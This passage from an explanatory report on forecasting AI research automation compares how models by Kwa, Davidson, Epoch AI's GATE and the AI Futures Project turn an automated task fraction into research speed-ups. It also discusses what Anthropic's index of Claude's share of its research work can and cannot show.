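Whether this matters depends on the question. Estimating how much research a laboratory will do in a year requires the average of 1/(1 − f), which is infinite under the uniform distribution. Estimating how long a fixed programme of research will take requires the average of 1 − f, which depends only on the mean of f, and the uniform distribution gives an answer of five years. The median speed-up also avoids the problem, because an extreme value counts no more than any other value above the median.

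### Substitution, limited AI labour and computing power

The formula treats every task as indispensable, but tasks can partly substitute for one another. For example, a team that still needs people to choose its experiments could choose them less carefully and have AI run many more.

Economists usually describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If Tᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, then

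output = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A very negative ρ means that tasks can hardly replace one another, and the closer ρ is to zero, the better they can. METR reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses ρ = −2 for coding tasks, which allows weak substitution. If people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and AI supplies unlimited amounts of the others, the speed-up becomes

(1/(1 − f))^(1 − 1/ρ)

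With ρ = −2 the exponent is 1.5, so substitution makes the speed-up larger. It also makes an infinite average more likely, since a beta distribution now needs β above 1.5 for the average to be finite.

The result is weaker when AI labour is limited. In the last column of the next table, AI can do up to 100 times as much of each automated task as the staff originally did.

| f | No substitution | ρ = −2, unlimited AI labour | ρ = −2, limited AI labour |
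|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 | 8.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

With limited AI labour and some substitution, raising the automated fraction f from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed-up by 3.3 instead of 10. The limit makes the average speed-up finite, and substitution spreads the gains more evenly over the range of f. If f is uniform, the average speed-up under the same limit is about 11 with ρ = −2 and 5.6 with no substitution.

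AI research also needs computing power to run experiments. In Kwa's model, research output is proportional to labour raised to a power k, multiplied by computing power raised to another. His ranges imply a k between about 0.1 and 0.35. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by ten but research output by only 10^k, which is between 1.25 and 2.2. The research speed-up, (1/(1 − f))^k, has a finite average for any beta distribution with β above k. For a uniform f, that average is 1/(1 − k), or at most about 1.5. Treating the labour speed-up as a speed-up of research as a whole therefore greatly overstates the effect of the upper tail.

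### How f rises in the models

Most of these models make f depend on effective compute rather than drawing its value for a future year directly. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its software.

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, which set the pattern for later work, estimates how much more effective compute AI would need to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value in 2020. It also estimates how long that step would take. The Monte Carlo analysis in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for the step from 20% to 100%, if AGI arrives before 2100. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating his model moves the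 AGI median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a similar approach, but its f is the automated share of all labour tasks, not just research tasks. From an initial level, f rises by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches exactly 100%.

Kwa's model uses a logistic curve, which is a straight line in log-odds:

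logit(f) = v × (ln E − ln E₅₀)

Here E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can automate half of the tasks, and v determines how steeply automation rises. The table compares the two curves, which both start at 10% and reach 70% after four tenfold increases in E. The logistic has 1/v = 3.0, which is within Kwa's range. The speed-ups use the simple formula, although GATE does not.

| Tenfold increases in effective compute | f, straight line | Speed-up | f, logistic | Speed-up |
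|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.7 | 34% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 3.3 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 85% | 6.7 | 83% | 6.0 |
| 6 | 100% | Infinite | 91% | 11.7 |

Nobody could tell these curves apart up to the fifth increase with the data companies now release, but at the sixth they differ completely. GATE avoids an infinite result because its tasks are imperfect substitutes and the supply of AI labour depends on the available computing power.

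Kwa gives two reasons for using the logistic. It is the simplest way to turn any real number into a fraction between 0 and 1. He also expects that once AI does more than half of the research, each further unit of progress will automate a constant share of the remaining work. The logistic fits this expectation approximately at first and more closely as f rises. Increasing the log-odds of f by one removes 46% of the remaining work when f starts at 50%, and 62% when it starts at 95%.

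Under this curve, the speed-up is 1 + (E/E₅₀)^v, which grows as a power of effective compute but stays finite because f never reaches 100%. The curve would therefore never reach Davidson's endpoint, and Kwa forecasts the date of 99% automation instead. The choice of 99% matters because, starting from 20%, reaching 99.9% requires moving 39% further in log-odds than reaching 99%.

The AI Futures Project also uses a logistic for coding, but by default its curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, as METR describes it. The fraction therefore reaches 100% at a finite amount of effective compute, where an ordinary logistic would be at about 95%. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The ceiling is above 100% because the AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder, a system that can replace a project's entire coding staff, will arrive, and an ordinary logistic never reaches 100%.

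### What goes into the simulations

GATE gives each input a default value and a range, and users can choose presets at the median, 5th and 95th percentiles. The default for the initial f is 10%, with a range from 5% to 20%. GATE bases this on the share of world output spent on computing and on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of how far automation changed production between 1987 and 2017. The effective compute needed for full automation ranges from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ operations, a factor of 100 million.

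GATE has an option to add uncertainty about the automation curve. The user lists several curves, five by default, and gives each a probability. The curves all follow the same path at first, but all except one stop below 100%. A simulated planner, who decides how much to invest, rules out each curve that stops early once automation passes its ceiling. The true curve always reaches full automation, so the uncertainty affects only the planner's decisions. The option therefore cannot represent a belief that automation may stall at 80%.

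The AI Futures Project runs Monte Carlo simulations with different parameter settings. Only some of the settings are based on data, and the others are its forecasters' intuitive guesses. Its earlier model had a median of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the December 2025 version gives 2032. The project attributes most of the change to a better treatment of how automation speeds up research. METR notes that the forecast is also sensitive to whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier than the last. Changing this input can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

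Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. He draws them independently from triangular distributions, over ranges he describes as educated guesses. For f in January 2026, the range is 25% to 50%, which gives a speed-up between 1.33 and 2. The choice of distribution family hardly matters for this input, because the range ends far from 1. A symmetric triangular distribution gives an average speed-up of 1.61, and a uniform distribution gives 1.62.

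The range for 1/v, from 1.5 to 4.2, matters much more. With that range, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds of f by between 1.7 and 4.6. In Kwa's model, software efficiency is growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold in early 2026, so effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. If those rates continued, f would take between 3 and 8.4 years to rise from 37.5%, the middle of his range, to 99%. In his full simulations, automation speeds up research and the growth of computing power slows after 2029, and the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date. In his sensitivity analysis, 1/v and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find delay automation the most.

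The triangular distributions do little harm here because the uncertainty enters through v and the date is a median. They would matter more if Kwa had drawn f for 2032 from a triangular distribution ending at 1 and reported the average speed-up.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August.

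The table shows the same rise of 25 percentage points at three places on the range. The last column is calculated as if the share were f.

| Change in the share | Rise in log-odds | Speed-up if the share were f |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 26% | 3.55 | 1.01 to 1.35 |
| 37.5% to 62.5% | 1.02 | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| 74% to 99% | 3.55 | 3.8 to 100 |

On the log-odds scale, Claude's rise is as large as one from 74% to 99%, although it would speed up research far less. The scale also exaggerates uncertainty about small numbers. If the February share was 0.1% rather than 1%, the rise in percentage points is nearly the same, but the rise in log-odds is 5.9. A straight line in log-odds would then reach 99% in early 2027, compared with mid-2027 if the February share was 1%. A straight line in percentage points would reach 99% in early 2028. These extrapolations from two readings are unreliable, especially since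 one reading is only an upper limit.

The share also differs from f in the models. Kwa puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, when Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's work. If these were the same quantity, at least one of the figures would be badly wrong. In the models, an automated task takes no human time. At AL4 a person still supervises, and Anthropic reports that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area it measured, so on the strictest reading f is zero in all of those areas.

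But AI also saves time on tasks it does not lead. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is at AL3 or above, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. If AL4 saves 80% of the human time on a task and AL3 saves 30%, then with 26% of the work at AL4 and 64% at AL3, the total saving is 40%, for a speed-up of 1.7. If AL4 instead saves 50% and AL3 saves nothing, the speed-up is 1.15. We can't tell from the index which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

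New tasks can also distort the share. If a team has 100 tasks and its AI agents take on 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of all the work, yet the team's original tasks take as long as before. The models define f over a fixed set of tasks, so added tasks do not change it.

Speeding up some tasks can also leave people with more to do elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude generated more code, human review became the constraint, which Anthropic described as a textbook example of Amdahl's law. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how fast the whole process runs.

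Anthropic built the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages, and outsiders have little to compare it with. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics that could fill the gap, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from staff surveys.

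Kwa suggests estimating f from randomized trials that measure how much faster people work with AI. In his model, a speed-up of u corresponds to f = 1 − 1/u, so a team that works 1.5 times as fast has an f of one third. The conversion also helps experts judge future values of f, because they may find it hard to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. An interviewer can instead ask how many days of human work would remain in a project that now takes 1,000. An answer of 10 days corresponds to 99%, and 1 day to 99.9%.
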